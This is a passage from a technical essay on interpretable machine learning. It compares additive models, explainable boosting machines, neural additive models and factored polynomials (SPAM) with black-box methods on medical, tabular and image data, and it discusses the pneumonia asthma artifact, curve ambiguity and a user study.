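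Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues reused one of the project's data sets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The data set has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They trained additive models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also used a modern hospital's records to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

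| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Boosted trees are a long sequence of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. They scored slightly below the additive models on pneumonia and tied with the better one on readmission. The table has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the same pneumonia data. That would put them near 0.863, about level with the additive model. The order of the top models is uncertain. If patients in the test set died at the overall rate, about 470 of them died, which gives each AUC a standard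 error of about 0.011. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but a difference of 0.005 could still be chance.

Most of the gain over logistic regression came from the shapes of the curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen for each measurement, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, most of its lead of 0.014. The pairwise terms raised the AUC by only 0.003.

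The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but here the pattern is visible because asthma has its own graph, one of 56 in the model. A doctor can delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other 55. Logistic regression allows the same repair by changing one weight, but the additive model is more accurate. Caruana and colleagues describe this repair but don't report that doctors made it or tested the edited model on patients.

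Accuracy scores would not have revealed the fault, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The harmful pattern therefore improved the model's test score, and deleting it would probably lower the AUC a little. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a medical model with an AUC of 0.95 on test data and said it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

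The other graphs showed more problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, the code for "normal or not measured". A linear or quadratic term would treat that 0 as an actual heart rate, while a free curve can give it its own level.

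One pairwise term combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age for patients without cancer. Among patients with cancer, it is highest for the youngest and falls with age, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. A sum of separate age and cancer curves cannot represent this, because both groups would share the same age curve.

The readmission model is much harder to read because it has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check. The researchers instead sorted the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk. Each term adds to the log odds, the logarithm of the chance of readmission divided by the chance of no readmission. For one patient with a predicted chance of 93%, the six largest terms were all drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of treating it. Together they added 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7.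 A doctor can follow that explanation, and it gives the exact contributions of those six terms. But a fault like the asthma pattern could stay hidden among the thousands of terms until someone happened to look at a patient it affected.

### Fitting the curves and choosing the pairs

The general form of an additive model with pairs is

g(E[y]) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve and each fᵢⱼ is a surface. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. When the outcome is a number such as a price, g usually does nothing. When the outcome is yes or no, E[y] is a probability and g turns it into log odds. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains, linear models are the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Degree-2 polynomials are a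 special case too, with parabolas for the curves and surfaces of the form c·xᵢxⱼ.

Pairwise surfaces let an additive model learn exclusive-or. With only single-feature curves, the model does no better than a linear model, because both curves come out flat. Adding one surface f₁₂ gives the exact answer. The same is true for any product of two independent features that average zero, because the average of x₁x₂ at a fixed value of x₁ is x₁ times zero. Even a model with pairwise surfaces can't learn the parity of three bits, since no two of the bits carry any information about the answer.

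The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the current version of the method that Caruana and colleagues used. Training starts with every feature's curve flat. The algorithm computes the residuals, the gaps between the actual outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a very small decision tree to them using only the first feature. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. Then it recomputes the residuals, repeats the process for the second feature, and so on, cycling through all the features many times. A tree on one feature is a step function, and a sum of step functions of the same feature is another step function, so each feature still has a single graph after thousands of rounds.

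The algorithm repeats this procedure on many random resamples of the data (100 in the pneumonia study) and averages the results. Averaging smooths out chance patterns in the sample, and the spread across repetitions gives error bars for each curve.

After fitting the single-feature curves, the algorithm ranks every possible pair of features by how much it would reduce the remaining residuals, and keeps the best few. A fast way to rank a pair is to split each of its features at one value, which divides the patients into four groups, and measure how much error remains when each group gets its own average. The number of pairs to keep is chosen by cross-validation, which means testing on parts of the training data held back from fitting. The pneumonia model includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A full degree-2 polynomial in the same features would include all 1,035 products, so this selection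 is much of the reason the additive model is easier to read.

### Neural additive models

Neural networks can also learn the curves in an additive model. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each feature its own small network, added up the outputs, and trained all the networks together. The weights are opaque, but each network takes only one feature as input, so a graph of its output against that feature completely describes what the network does.

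Ordinary ReLU networks learned curves that were too smooth for real medical data, which often contain jumps, for example at a threshold where doctors begin a treatment. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also tried a unit that computes f(eʷ(x − b)), where f is ReLU with a ceiling. Because the weight w is an exponent, a value of only 4 gives a slope of about 55, so small changes during training can create or move a sharp step. These units overfit easily and need strong regularization, such as dropout.

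| Model | Deaths in intensive care, AUC | Card fraud, AUC | California house prices, error | Credit scores, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Deep neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

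(The AUC in this table is the area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure that people often prefer for rare outcomes.)

On the two yes-or-no tasks, the additive models match the deep network to within the variation between test splits, though boosted trees do slightly better on intensive care. The additive models' error is about 5% higher than the network's on credit scores and 13 to 14% higher on house prices. The house-price gap is much too large to be due to chance.

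Location probably explains much of the gap on house prices. The neural additive model's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. But San Francisco has almost the same longitude as Redding, a much cheaper city about 300 kilometres further north, so the curve adds nearly the same amount to the predicted price in both. The latitude curve can correct this for Redding only by also lowering the predicted price of every other house that far north. A pairwise term for latitude and longitude would solve this, and a reader could view it as a price map.

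### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is mostly a myth

Results like those on pneumonia support Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth. She limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records. On such data, she argues, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once the features are properly prepared. A readable model helps with that preparation because people can spot errors in the data, as with the missing heart rates, correct them and refit the model. A comparison that runs every method once on a fixed table may therefore understate how accurate a readable model would be after such corrections.

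Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She reported that a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which can use more than a hundred pieces of information.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. When outcomes are noisy, many models in a large class fit the data about equally well, so the set of models whose error is within some small ε of the best is large. Breiman called the existence of many different models like this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that a large and varied set of these models probably includes a simple one.

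The weak point in Rudin's argument is the word "probably", because a set of models can be very large without including a readable one. Infinitely many settings of a network's weights compute exclusive-or perfectly, yet no linear classifier comes within 20 percentage points of their accuracy. In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, the argument works only if the readable class has a low approximation error on the task, which one learns by fitting a good readable model. Rudin's reasoning does give a strong reason to try one before settling for a black box, especially when the outcome is noisy.

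Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a study by Hand, from more than 15 years before, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a large public collection of data sets. Whether that is enough depends on the use. On the pneumonia data, logistic regression has 96% of the additive model's advantage over guessing, measured as AUC above 0.5, but the remaining 4% still affects how hospitals would rank their patients.

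Rudin concludes more broadly that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, dispute the underlying idea that one has to understand a method to trust it. They argue that scientists can show an opaque method is reliable by checking its results with independent methods, and that astronomers can do this for images of black holes. This seems right, but the pneumonia project had no independent check. The only available check was more data from the same hospitals, where asthmatic patients had received the same special care.

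### Recent comparisons

The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, covers 216 tables from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. It includes 16 interpretable models, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, but only 12 are distinct because several appear in both groups.

On the 137 tables with numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. The next group contained symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural additive model called IGANN, and polynomial regression with a lasso penalty (which sets many coefficients to zero). Linear models and single decision trees ranked lower. On the 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were hard to tell apart.

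With the penalty, ordinary polynomials clearly beat linear models, but they used many more terms and lost to free curves with pairwise terms. They also compared less well when the researchers left out a quarter of the range of outcomes during training and tested on that quarter, which is consistent with the poor extrapolation of polynomials on the Crossfit data. The comparison includes no boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so it shows which readable model to try first but not how close the best one comes to a black box's performance.

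The inventors of IGANN had reported that it could beat EBMs on the same collection. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they had set the number of pairwise terms in the EBM to zero. With those terms restored, EBMs usually performed better.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, mainly study the quality of post-hoc explanations, but they also trained reference models, including black boxes, on 13 real tabular datasets. On the yes-or-no tasks, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model made of splines (smooth curves assembled from polynomial pieces), and 0.883 for a linear model. The additive model thus closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes.

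Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, which their additive model could not represent without pairwise terms. Some of it may come from the splines. In the pneumonia study, a spline version missed sharp changes and was closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to the tree-based additive model. An EBM with pairwise terms might therefore have closed more of the gap. However, 0.917 is an average over four types of black-box model (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), and a user would pick the best one for each table. The tables were also small, with 270 to 5,404 rows for the yes-or-no tasks, and larger tables give a flexible model more chance to learn interactions reliably.

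The same experiments show roughly how additive the black boxes were. Selbæk and Hammer extracted one curve per feature from each black box, fitted a weight to each curve and added them up. The best such sums reproduced about 82% of the variance in the black boxes' predictions on new cases. The other 18% is an upper estimate of what the interactions contribute, because the extracted curves may not be the best possible ones. Using probabilities also complicates the figure, since a model that is exactly additive in log odds isn't exactly additive in probabilities. The unexplained variation corresponds to little AUC, presumably because some of it was noise that the black boxes had fitted and some changed the size of the predictions without changing how the patients ranked.

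Kruschel and colleagues (2025) most directly addressed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off on such data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes this as strong evidence against the trade-off, and chose EBMs and IGANN for its own tests because they had offered the best combinations of accuracy and readability in that comparison. The conclusion is about averages across datasets, so there can still be a large gap on a particular dataset, such as the one on California house prices.

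### Boosted trees, TabPFN and the current baseline

On tabular data, tree ensembles are often a better standard of comparison than neural networks. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, tested 45 data sets with up to about 10,000 training rows each and found that boosted trees and random forests generally beat the neural networks of the time, with less tuning. A readable model that only matches a neural network may therefore be less accurate than the best black box. The pneumonia study's comparisons with boosted trees are more informative for this reason than a comparison with a neural network alone would have been.

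TabPFN then raised the baseline again. It is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained once on millions of artificial tables so that it can handle new tables without further training. A user gives it all the training rows with their answers, along with the rows to predict, and it outputs the predictions. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that TabPFN beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. When predicting categories, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, accepts up to 50,000 rows.

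These results come from TabPFN's own developers, but they still weaken the evidence that additive models match black boxes. Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with random forests and boosted trees from before 2015, Agarwal and colleagues with XGBoost, and Selbæk and Hammer with four standard methods. None of these studies included TabPFN. They show that additive models can match the black boxes most people were using, but the gap to the best available black box is probably larger, at least on small tables. TabPFN is also far less readable than the models it beats, because each prediction depends on the weights of a large network and the entire training table.

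How much accuracy TabPFN could add depends on how noisy the data is. On a noisy table, the additive model may already be near the limit of what any method can predict. On the pneumonia data, five quite different methods scored within 0.015 of one another, which suggests such a limit but doesn't prove it.

### Different curves from the same data

Even if an additive model is accurate enough, its curves may mislead, because a different algorithm can fit different curves to the same data and predict equally well. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) is the main study of this problem for generalized additive models, and finds that the fitted models can even contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from the intensive-care data, where their special units produced jagged curves and ordinary units produced smooth ones, both with an AUC of about 0.829. A doctor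 checking whether risk jumps at some level of bilirubin would reach different conclusions from the two sets of curves.

Where a feature has few cases, almost any curve fits. In the pneumonia model, risk seems to drop after age 100, but Caruana and colleagues don't believe the drop is real because so few patients were that old.

Overlapping features cause a more serious problem. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal for every patient, you can add any function h to the first curve and subtract it from the second without changing any prediction much. The readmission model has separate curves for the number of hospital stays in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. For one patient, these curves added 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log odds. The total of 0.79 is probably well determined, but the split is partly arbitrary because the three counts include mostly the same stays. Collinearity causes the same problem for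 the coefficients of polynomials.

It also affects the repair of the asthma term. Other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, probably overlap with asthma, so their curves may show part of the same false protective effect. Deleting the asthma term from the trained model would leave that part in place. Deleting the feature and retraining could make the problem worse by moving the whole effect into other features' curves, where nobody would look for it.

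The third difficulty arises only with pairs. Let y = x₁x₂ for two independent features that are each 0 or 1 half of the time. One can draw this as two flat curves and a surface that is high in one corner. But it is also true that

x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½),

which gives each feature a curve that rises by ½, plus a checkerboard surface. All the predictions are identical, yet in the first drawing neither feature does anything alone and in the second each has a clear effect. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describes several kinds of ambiguity in additive models and urges restraint in calling them interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

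When the features are independent, requiring every surface to average zero along each row and each column resolves the last ambiguity, because it forces anything that a single feature can explain into that feature's curve. Only the second drawing meets this requirement. For sparse data, error bars help, and Agarwal and colleagues overlay the curves of many separately trained models to show where they diverge. Neither method settles how to divide an effect between overlapping features. Error bars from one algorithm also understate the uncertainty, because they don't include the curves that another algorithm would produce. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* recommends tree-based additive models as the most trustworthy on balance, partly because models that use only a few features can miss patterns that matter for small groups of patients.

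Another reply is that a curve always shows exactly what the model does, even when it may not describe the world accurately. Someone who wants to know how the model will treat an asthmatic patient can find out from the graphs, whichever algorithm fitted them. That is enough to check a model before using it, but not to learn medicine from it, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as causal. Large patterns in a curve also tend to be more reliable than small ones. The rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all found that asthma appeared to protect patients, while Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the additive model's small jump in risk at age 86 may be an accident of the fit.

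## Factored polynomials for large datasets

An explainable boosting machine ranks every possible pair of features and keeps a few. The pneumonia data has 1,035 pairs, and the readmission data has 7.8 million. 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,828 messages on 20 subjects, has 146,016 word features and therefore 10.7 billion pairs, too many to rank one by one. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) instead fit all the pairs at once in a compressed form. They claim that their method, SPAM (scalable polynomial additive models), matches deep networks and boosted trees on real datasets while staying interpretable.

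### Writing interactions as squares

A degree-2 polynomial in d features has the form

P(x) = b + ⟨w, x⟩ + Σⱼ Σₖ Wⱼₖxⱼxₖ,

where ⟨w, x⟩ is shorthand for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and W is a d × d table of coefficients. Each product appears twice, as xⱼxₖ and as xₖxⱼ, so we can split its coefficient evenly between the two entries and make the table symmetric. Linear algebra guarantees that every symmetric table is a sum of at most d simple tables, each built from one vector u and one number λ:

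Wⱼₖ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢⱼuᵢₖ.

The smallest number of simple tables that works is the rank, r. If we put this sum into the polynomial, the ith part becomes λᵢ(Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ)(Σₖ uᵢₖxₖ). The two brackets contain the same weighted sum, so their product is a square, and

P(x) = b + ⟨w, x⟩ + λ₁⟨u₁, x⟩² + … + λᵣ⟨uᵣ, x⟩².

Degree 3 adds terms of the form λ⟨u, x⟩³, and higher degrees follow the same pattern. SPAM learns the λs and the vectors directly, so it never has to store W.

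Suppose one of the terms is 0.5(x₁ + 2x₂)², with λ = 0.5 and u = (1, 2). Expanding it gives

0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂²,

so it contains the interaction 2x₁x₂. In general, the coefficient of xⱼxₖ is 2Σᵢ λᵢuᵢⱼuᵢₖ. A computer can work this out for any pair without expanding the rest of the polynomial, so the model is analysable from its weights. Exclusive-or takes a single square, (x₁ − x₂)².

Writing out every coefficient of degree k takes about dᵏ numbers, while the factored form takes r(d + 1). Dubey and colleagues share the same vectors across categories and give each category its own λs, linear weights and constant. For the 20 subjects in Newsgroups, a full degree-2 polynomial needs about 213 billion coefficients, while a factored one of rank 100 needs about 17.5 million.

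Degree-2 SPAM is the same function as a neural network with one hidden layer of r squaring units, plus a linear term. Cheng and colleagues began their argument with such networks.

Factoring makes training harder. Ordinary polynomial regression is linear in its coefficients, so least squares can find the best fit directly. In the factored form, the weights multiply one another, so training is no longer guaranteed to find the best fit. Dubey and colleagues argue that the problem is still convex, with no bad local optima, if the data and all the weights are non-negative. But in such a model, raising a feature could never lower the prediction, so the model could not represent even exclusive-or. In practice, they drop the restriction and train by gradient descent, as people do with ordinary networks.

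### Rescaled features and learned curves

Dubey and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, so products of features are often tiny. For example, two features of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025. To keep interactions on the same scale as single features, SPAM takes the square root of each feature before computing the degree-2 terms, the cube root before the degree-3 terms, and so on. The interaction between features of 0.5 and 0.6 then uses their geometric mean, about 0.55, instead of their product, 0.3.

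The result is no longer strictly a polynomial in the original features. The square root also turns squared terms into linear ones, since (√x)² = x. The basic version, which Dubey and colleagues call linear SPAM, therefore models the effect of each single feature as a straight line and uses terms in √(xⱼxₖ) for pairs. This is a serious limit where single features have curved effects, as in house prices.

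The neural version replaces the roots with a curve f for each feature, learned as in a neural additive model, and multiplies the curves' outputs. The interaction between features j and k becomes

2(Σᵢ λᵢuᵢⱼuᵢₖ) · fⱼ(xⱼ)fₖ(xₖ).

Every interaction that involves feature j uses the same curve fⱼ, so a reader needs one graph per feature and one number per pair, instead of a separate surface for each pair. This is less flexible, because a single product of two curves can't fit a diagonal ridge, such as the band of expensive houses along the California coast on a map of latitude and longitude.

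### The spectral-decay assumption

Factoring saves weights only if a small rank is enough, a limit that Dubey and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the polynomial x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x_{d−1}x_d pairs off all the features. Each product requires two squares, since x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so the sum has rank d. The λs all have the same magnitude, so dropping any of them loses a meaningful part of the function.

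The spectral-decay assumption excludes such cases. It requires that, in the best polynomial of the chosen degree, the λs in order of size shrink at least as fast as

C₁ · exp(−C₂ jᵞ),

where j is the position in the order and C₁, C₂ and γ are constants. Under this assumption, Dubey and colleagues bound how much worse the fitted model can be than the best polynomial of the same degree. One part of the bound grows with √(rd/n), where n is the number of training examples, and reflects estimation error. Another falls exponentially as r rises, and reflects what the smaller rank leaves out. A rank that grows only as a power of log d then suffices. If the λs shrink more slowly, the rank has to grow as a power of d itself.

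They checked the assumption on a model that recognises 200 bird species, and fitted C₁ = 0.54, C₂ = 0.006 and γ = 3. With these values the tenth λ is about 400 times smaller than the first, so each species needs only about ten squares. This is encouraging, but the assumption is about the best possible polynomial and the check used a trained one. Training itself may have pushed small λs towards zero. The bound also doesn't show whether the best polynomial of that degree is as accurate as a network.

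### Results on tables and text

Dubey and colleagues published these results in 2022. Higher is better in every row except house prices, where lower is better. In the last three rows, the features are concepts that another network extracted from images.

| Task (features) | Measure | Linear model | Linear SPAM, degree 2 | Neural SPAM, degree 2 | Best SPAM, degree 3 | Boosted trees | Neural network |
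|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (8) | error | 0.7354 | 0.6474 | 0.4914 | 0.4865 | 0.4428 | 0.5014 |
| FICO credit risk (23) | AUC | 0.7909 | 0.7940 | 0.8011 | 0.8024 | 0.7925 | 0.7936 |
| CoverType forest cover (54) | accuracy | 0.7254 | 0.7732 | 0.7770 | 0.8857 | 0.8860 | 0.9694 |
| Newsgroups (146,016) | accuracy | 0.8238 | 0.8472 | – | 0.8520 | 0.7677 | 0.8494 |
| CUB birds (278) | accuracy | 0.7451 | 0.7786 | 0.7762 | 0.7753 | 0.7186 | 0.7684 |
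| iNaturalist birds (278) | accuracy | 0.3932 | 0.4605 | 0.4689 | 0.4722 | – | 0.4584 |
| Household objects (2,618) | average precision | 0.1917 | 0.2361 | – | 0.2368 | – | 0.2376 |

Newsgroups is the best evidence for factoring. Pairwise terms close nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the network, and the remaining 0.0022 is smaller than the sampling error would be even if all 18,828 messages were in the test set. Additive models were impractical for this task because a neural additive model would have needed about 900 million weights, and Dubey and colleagues could not train explainable boosting machines on data this large. Still, the linear model already classifies 82% of the messages correctly, so most of the network's accuracy comes from single words.

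The FICO task is to predict which applicants for a home-equity loan will be poor risks. It is a weak test of polynomials, because a linear model reaches an AUC of 0.7909, close to the network's 0.7936. With about 2,100 applicants in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the row.

On house prices, neural SPAM slightly beat the network and tied with an explainable boosting machine with pairs (0.4919), but its error was 11% higher than that of boosted trees. The factoring made no difference here, because eight features can't produce a rank above 8 and the smallest rank that Dubey and colleagues tried was 25. Linear SPAM beat an ordinary linear model with all pairwise products (0.6474 against 0.7293), and since the rank didn't restrict the model, most of that improvement probably came from the square roots.

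CoverType, where the task is to identify the type of forest from map data, is the clear failure. The network scores 0.9694 and the degree-2 models about 0.77. Cheng and colleagues had counted this dataset as a win for polynomials, but polynomials do much worse than a well-tuned network.

Dubey and colleagues closed much of the gap by giving each feature eight curves instead of one, which raised the accuracy of degree-3 Neural SPAM from 0.8857 to 0.9405. A neural additive model with eight curves per feature gets only 0.7551, so the improvement depends on interactions. The larger Neural SPAM still makes almost twice as many errors as the network (5.95% against 3.06%).

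That model is also hard to read. It has about 1,300 curves, eight for each of the 54 features at each degree, and combines them in up to 24,804 triples of features. Dubey and colleagues write that additive models with interactions beyond pairs "are no longer interpretable", although their table lists the degree-3 models as interpretable. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* notes that additive models usually stop at pairs to keep the computation manageable and the model intelligible.

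On a second set of nine datasets, SPAM is compared with boosted trees but not with an ordinary neural network. Boosted trees win on six, while SPAM wins on deaths in intensive care, card fraud and a dataset called Epsilon. The widest margin in classification is on Higgs, where the task is to tell simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from those that don't. Neural SPAM misclassifies 27.5% of cases, compared with 23.3% for boosted trees and 29.7% for additive models without interactions. Adding pairwise interactions closes only about a third of the gap between additive models and boosted trees.

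Across both sets, pairwise terms match networks on most of the tasks, but the claim about boosted trees is too broad. All of these comparisons predate TabPFN.

### Birds, and the network that names their parts

In the bird experiment, the polynomial predicts species from attributes that a neural network detects, so the results don't show that polynomials can classify photographs from pixels. Dubey and colleagues use a concept bottleneck model, in which one model turns the raw input into named concepts and a second model makes the prediction from those concepts alone. The photographs come from CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species and labeled with attributes such as "brown leg" and "buff neck". A ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, learns to detect 278 such attributes in small patches of the photograph and passes on the highest score for each. SPAM then predicts the species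 from the 278 scores.

Only this last step is interpretable. A person can see that a certain pair of attributes counted towards "western gull", but not why the ResNet-50 gave either attribute a high score. If the ResNet-50 gives "black crown" a high score because of a shadow, the polynomial will still use that score.

The neural network in the table uses the same 278 scores. SPAM's lead on CUB, 0.7786 against 0.7684, is about 59 birds out of 5,794 and is best treated as a tie. This shows that a polynomial can use the concepts about as well as a network can, but not how much accuracy both models lose by seeing only the concepts. *CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a concept bottleneck can be inaccurate when the labels leave out information that the task requires. This probably affects the iNaturalist results, where no model classifies even half the birds correctly, since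 the concepts come from the detector for CUB's 200 species but the task has 1,486 categories.

The low-rank form helps on CUB. A model with a separate coefficient for every pair of concepts and each species fits about 7.7 million coefficients to 5,994 training images and scores 0.7617. A factored model of rank 800 has about 438,000 weights. Its rank is higher than the number of concepts, so the saving comes from sharing vectors between species. Restricting the model class seems to have improved accuracy by reducing estimation error, which is possible under Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis.

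In *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained SPAM without concepts, directly on pixels, which Dubey and colleagues had called an uninterpretable input. They compared it with their own variant.

| Model | MNIST digits, % correct | CIFAR-10 photographs, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 92.61 | 36.40 |
| SPAM, degree 2 | 96.09 | 45.27 |
| All pairs, not factored | 97.35 | 47.83 |
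| Best variant from Chen and colleagues | 98.73 | 66.24 |
| Feedforward network | 98.02 | 59.62 |
| Best published network | 99.87 | 99.10 |

Factoring lost accuracy here, since SPAM did worse than a model with all the pairs. Most of the variant's improvement on photographs comes from sliding a small patch of weights across the image, so that the same interactions apply at every position, as in a convolutional network. The variant beats a feedforward network but still trails the best convolutional and similar networks by 33 percentage points.

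Chen and colleagues explain their model's decisions with heat maps that give each pixel a single score. The scoring formula splits each interaction equally between its two pixels, which can hide the interaction completely. For example, in the exclusive-or polynomial (x₁ − x₂)² with both bits equal to 1, each bit contributes +1 by itself and −1 as its half of the interaction. Both bits therefore score 0, even though changing either one would change the output.

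*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) describes the same cancellation in SHAP, a popular method for explaining black boxes. Its remedy is a model made of a few products, each of which multiplies one positive curve per feature. A graph of each curve shows exactly how its feature scales that product. The paper reports that the model competes with black boxes on regression benchmarks. The reader still has to combine the products to see a feature's overall effect, so this works best when there are few products.

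### The user study

Dubey and colleagues tested interpretable models on people, which most work on such models never does. Each experiment had 150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants first studied eight photographs of birds, four that the model had assigned to species A and four to species B. Each photograph came with a list of the terms that had contributed most to the model's decision. Participants then saw only the lists for five new birds and guessed which of the two species the model had chosen for each.

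With seven terms per list, participants were right 71% of the time for SPAM, 67% for a linear model, and 65% for a neural network explained by LIME, a post-hoc method that approximates a black box near one input with a linear model. Guessing would give 50%. For both SPAM and LIME, participants were most accurate with seven terms and less accurate with longer lists.

About three of SPAM's seven terms were pairs, so its lists contained roughly ten attributes, while the others contained seven. The experiment with different lengths is evidence that the extra attributes alone don't explain why SPAM did better, because longer LIME lists didn't help.

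The advantage over LIME is statistically convincing, with a p-value of about 0.0002, but the advantage over the linear model is not. Dubey and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.038 for the latter, but their test statistic of 1.666 corresponds to about 0.048, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The safe reading is that pairwise terms did not make the model harder for people to follow, though it is uncertain whether they made it easier.

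To remove careless participants, Dubey and colleagues also kept only those who got the first bird right, then averaged over the other four. Someone guessing at random gets that bird right half the time, so this filter removes some guessers and probably raises all three scores.

The task measured whether people could predict the model's choice from a short list, which is a fair test of one part of readability. But most pairs were very different birds, such as a Baltimore oriole and a Pacific loon. A participant could succeed by matching attributes to the earlier examples, without understanding any interaction. The model chooses among 200 species, many of them much harder to tell apart.

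Participants in the bird study also didn't have to find a mistake in the model. In the pneumonia study, a readable model was valuable because a doctor could notice the asthma pattern and remove it. That requires reading the whole model, but participants in the bird study saw seven terms at a time from a polynomial with 38,503 possible pairs. Dubey and colleagues found that a penalty on dense vectors could reduce the pairs in use to 6% with little loss of accuracy. That still leaves about 2,300 pairs, with different coefficients for each species.

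### Fewer terms

Several later methods try to give people less to read. Duong and colleagues argue that explanations based on single features stop being useful when there are many features. In their method, a user sorts the features into broad groups, such as medical history or diet, and a small network compresses each group into one number. A factored polynomial then predicts the answer from these numbers. Duong and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than their baselines on six datasets. The polynomial is short, but as in the bird example, its inputs come from a network that nobody can read.

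Another approach is to discard features. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) applies it to datasets with up to 5,000 features. On the two datasets with the most features, versions that kept 500 were the most accurate additive models. Versions that kept only 50, which might be few enough for a person to read, did worse than the other additive models.

Limiting each interaction to a few features also makes a model easier to analyse by computer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measures how long it takes to compute explanations with mathematical guarantees for additive models of bicycle rentals. An explanation took about four minutes on average with two-way interactions and about 15 minutes with three-way interactions. With four-way interactions, only 32% of predictions got a usable explanation within an hour. Accuracy rose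 only from 0.916 with two-way interactions to 0.930 with four-way interactions.

Pairwise terms can also be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pairwise surfaces in explainable boosting machines are often too jagged to check against knowledge of the subject. *BAM* replaces them with 15 smooth bumps or dips, each a function of two features and simple enough to draw as a few ovals. On bicycle rentals, this model's error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for a boosting machine without pairs and 49.4 for one with them. On California house prices, its error was 0.589, compared with 0.550 without pairs and 0.462 with them. Simple pairwise terms can therefore do better than unrestricted single-feature curves when interactions are strong, but on both datasets the simpler surfaces raised the error by more than a quarter compared with the full pairwise model.

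## Sparse equations for physical systems

Penalising or capping the number of terms makes a model shorter, but on most data nothing guarantees that the short model is accurate. Physical systems such as pendulums, planets and fluids are an exception, because they obey laws that physicists can write in a line or two, often as low-degree polynomials in the right variables. This is the most favourable setting for polynomials, and people who work in it usually care more about the equation itself than about its predictions.

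### SINDy

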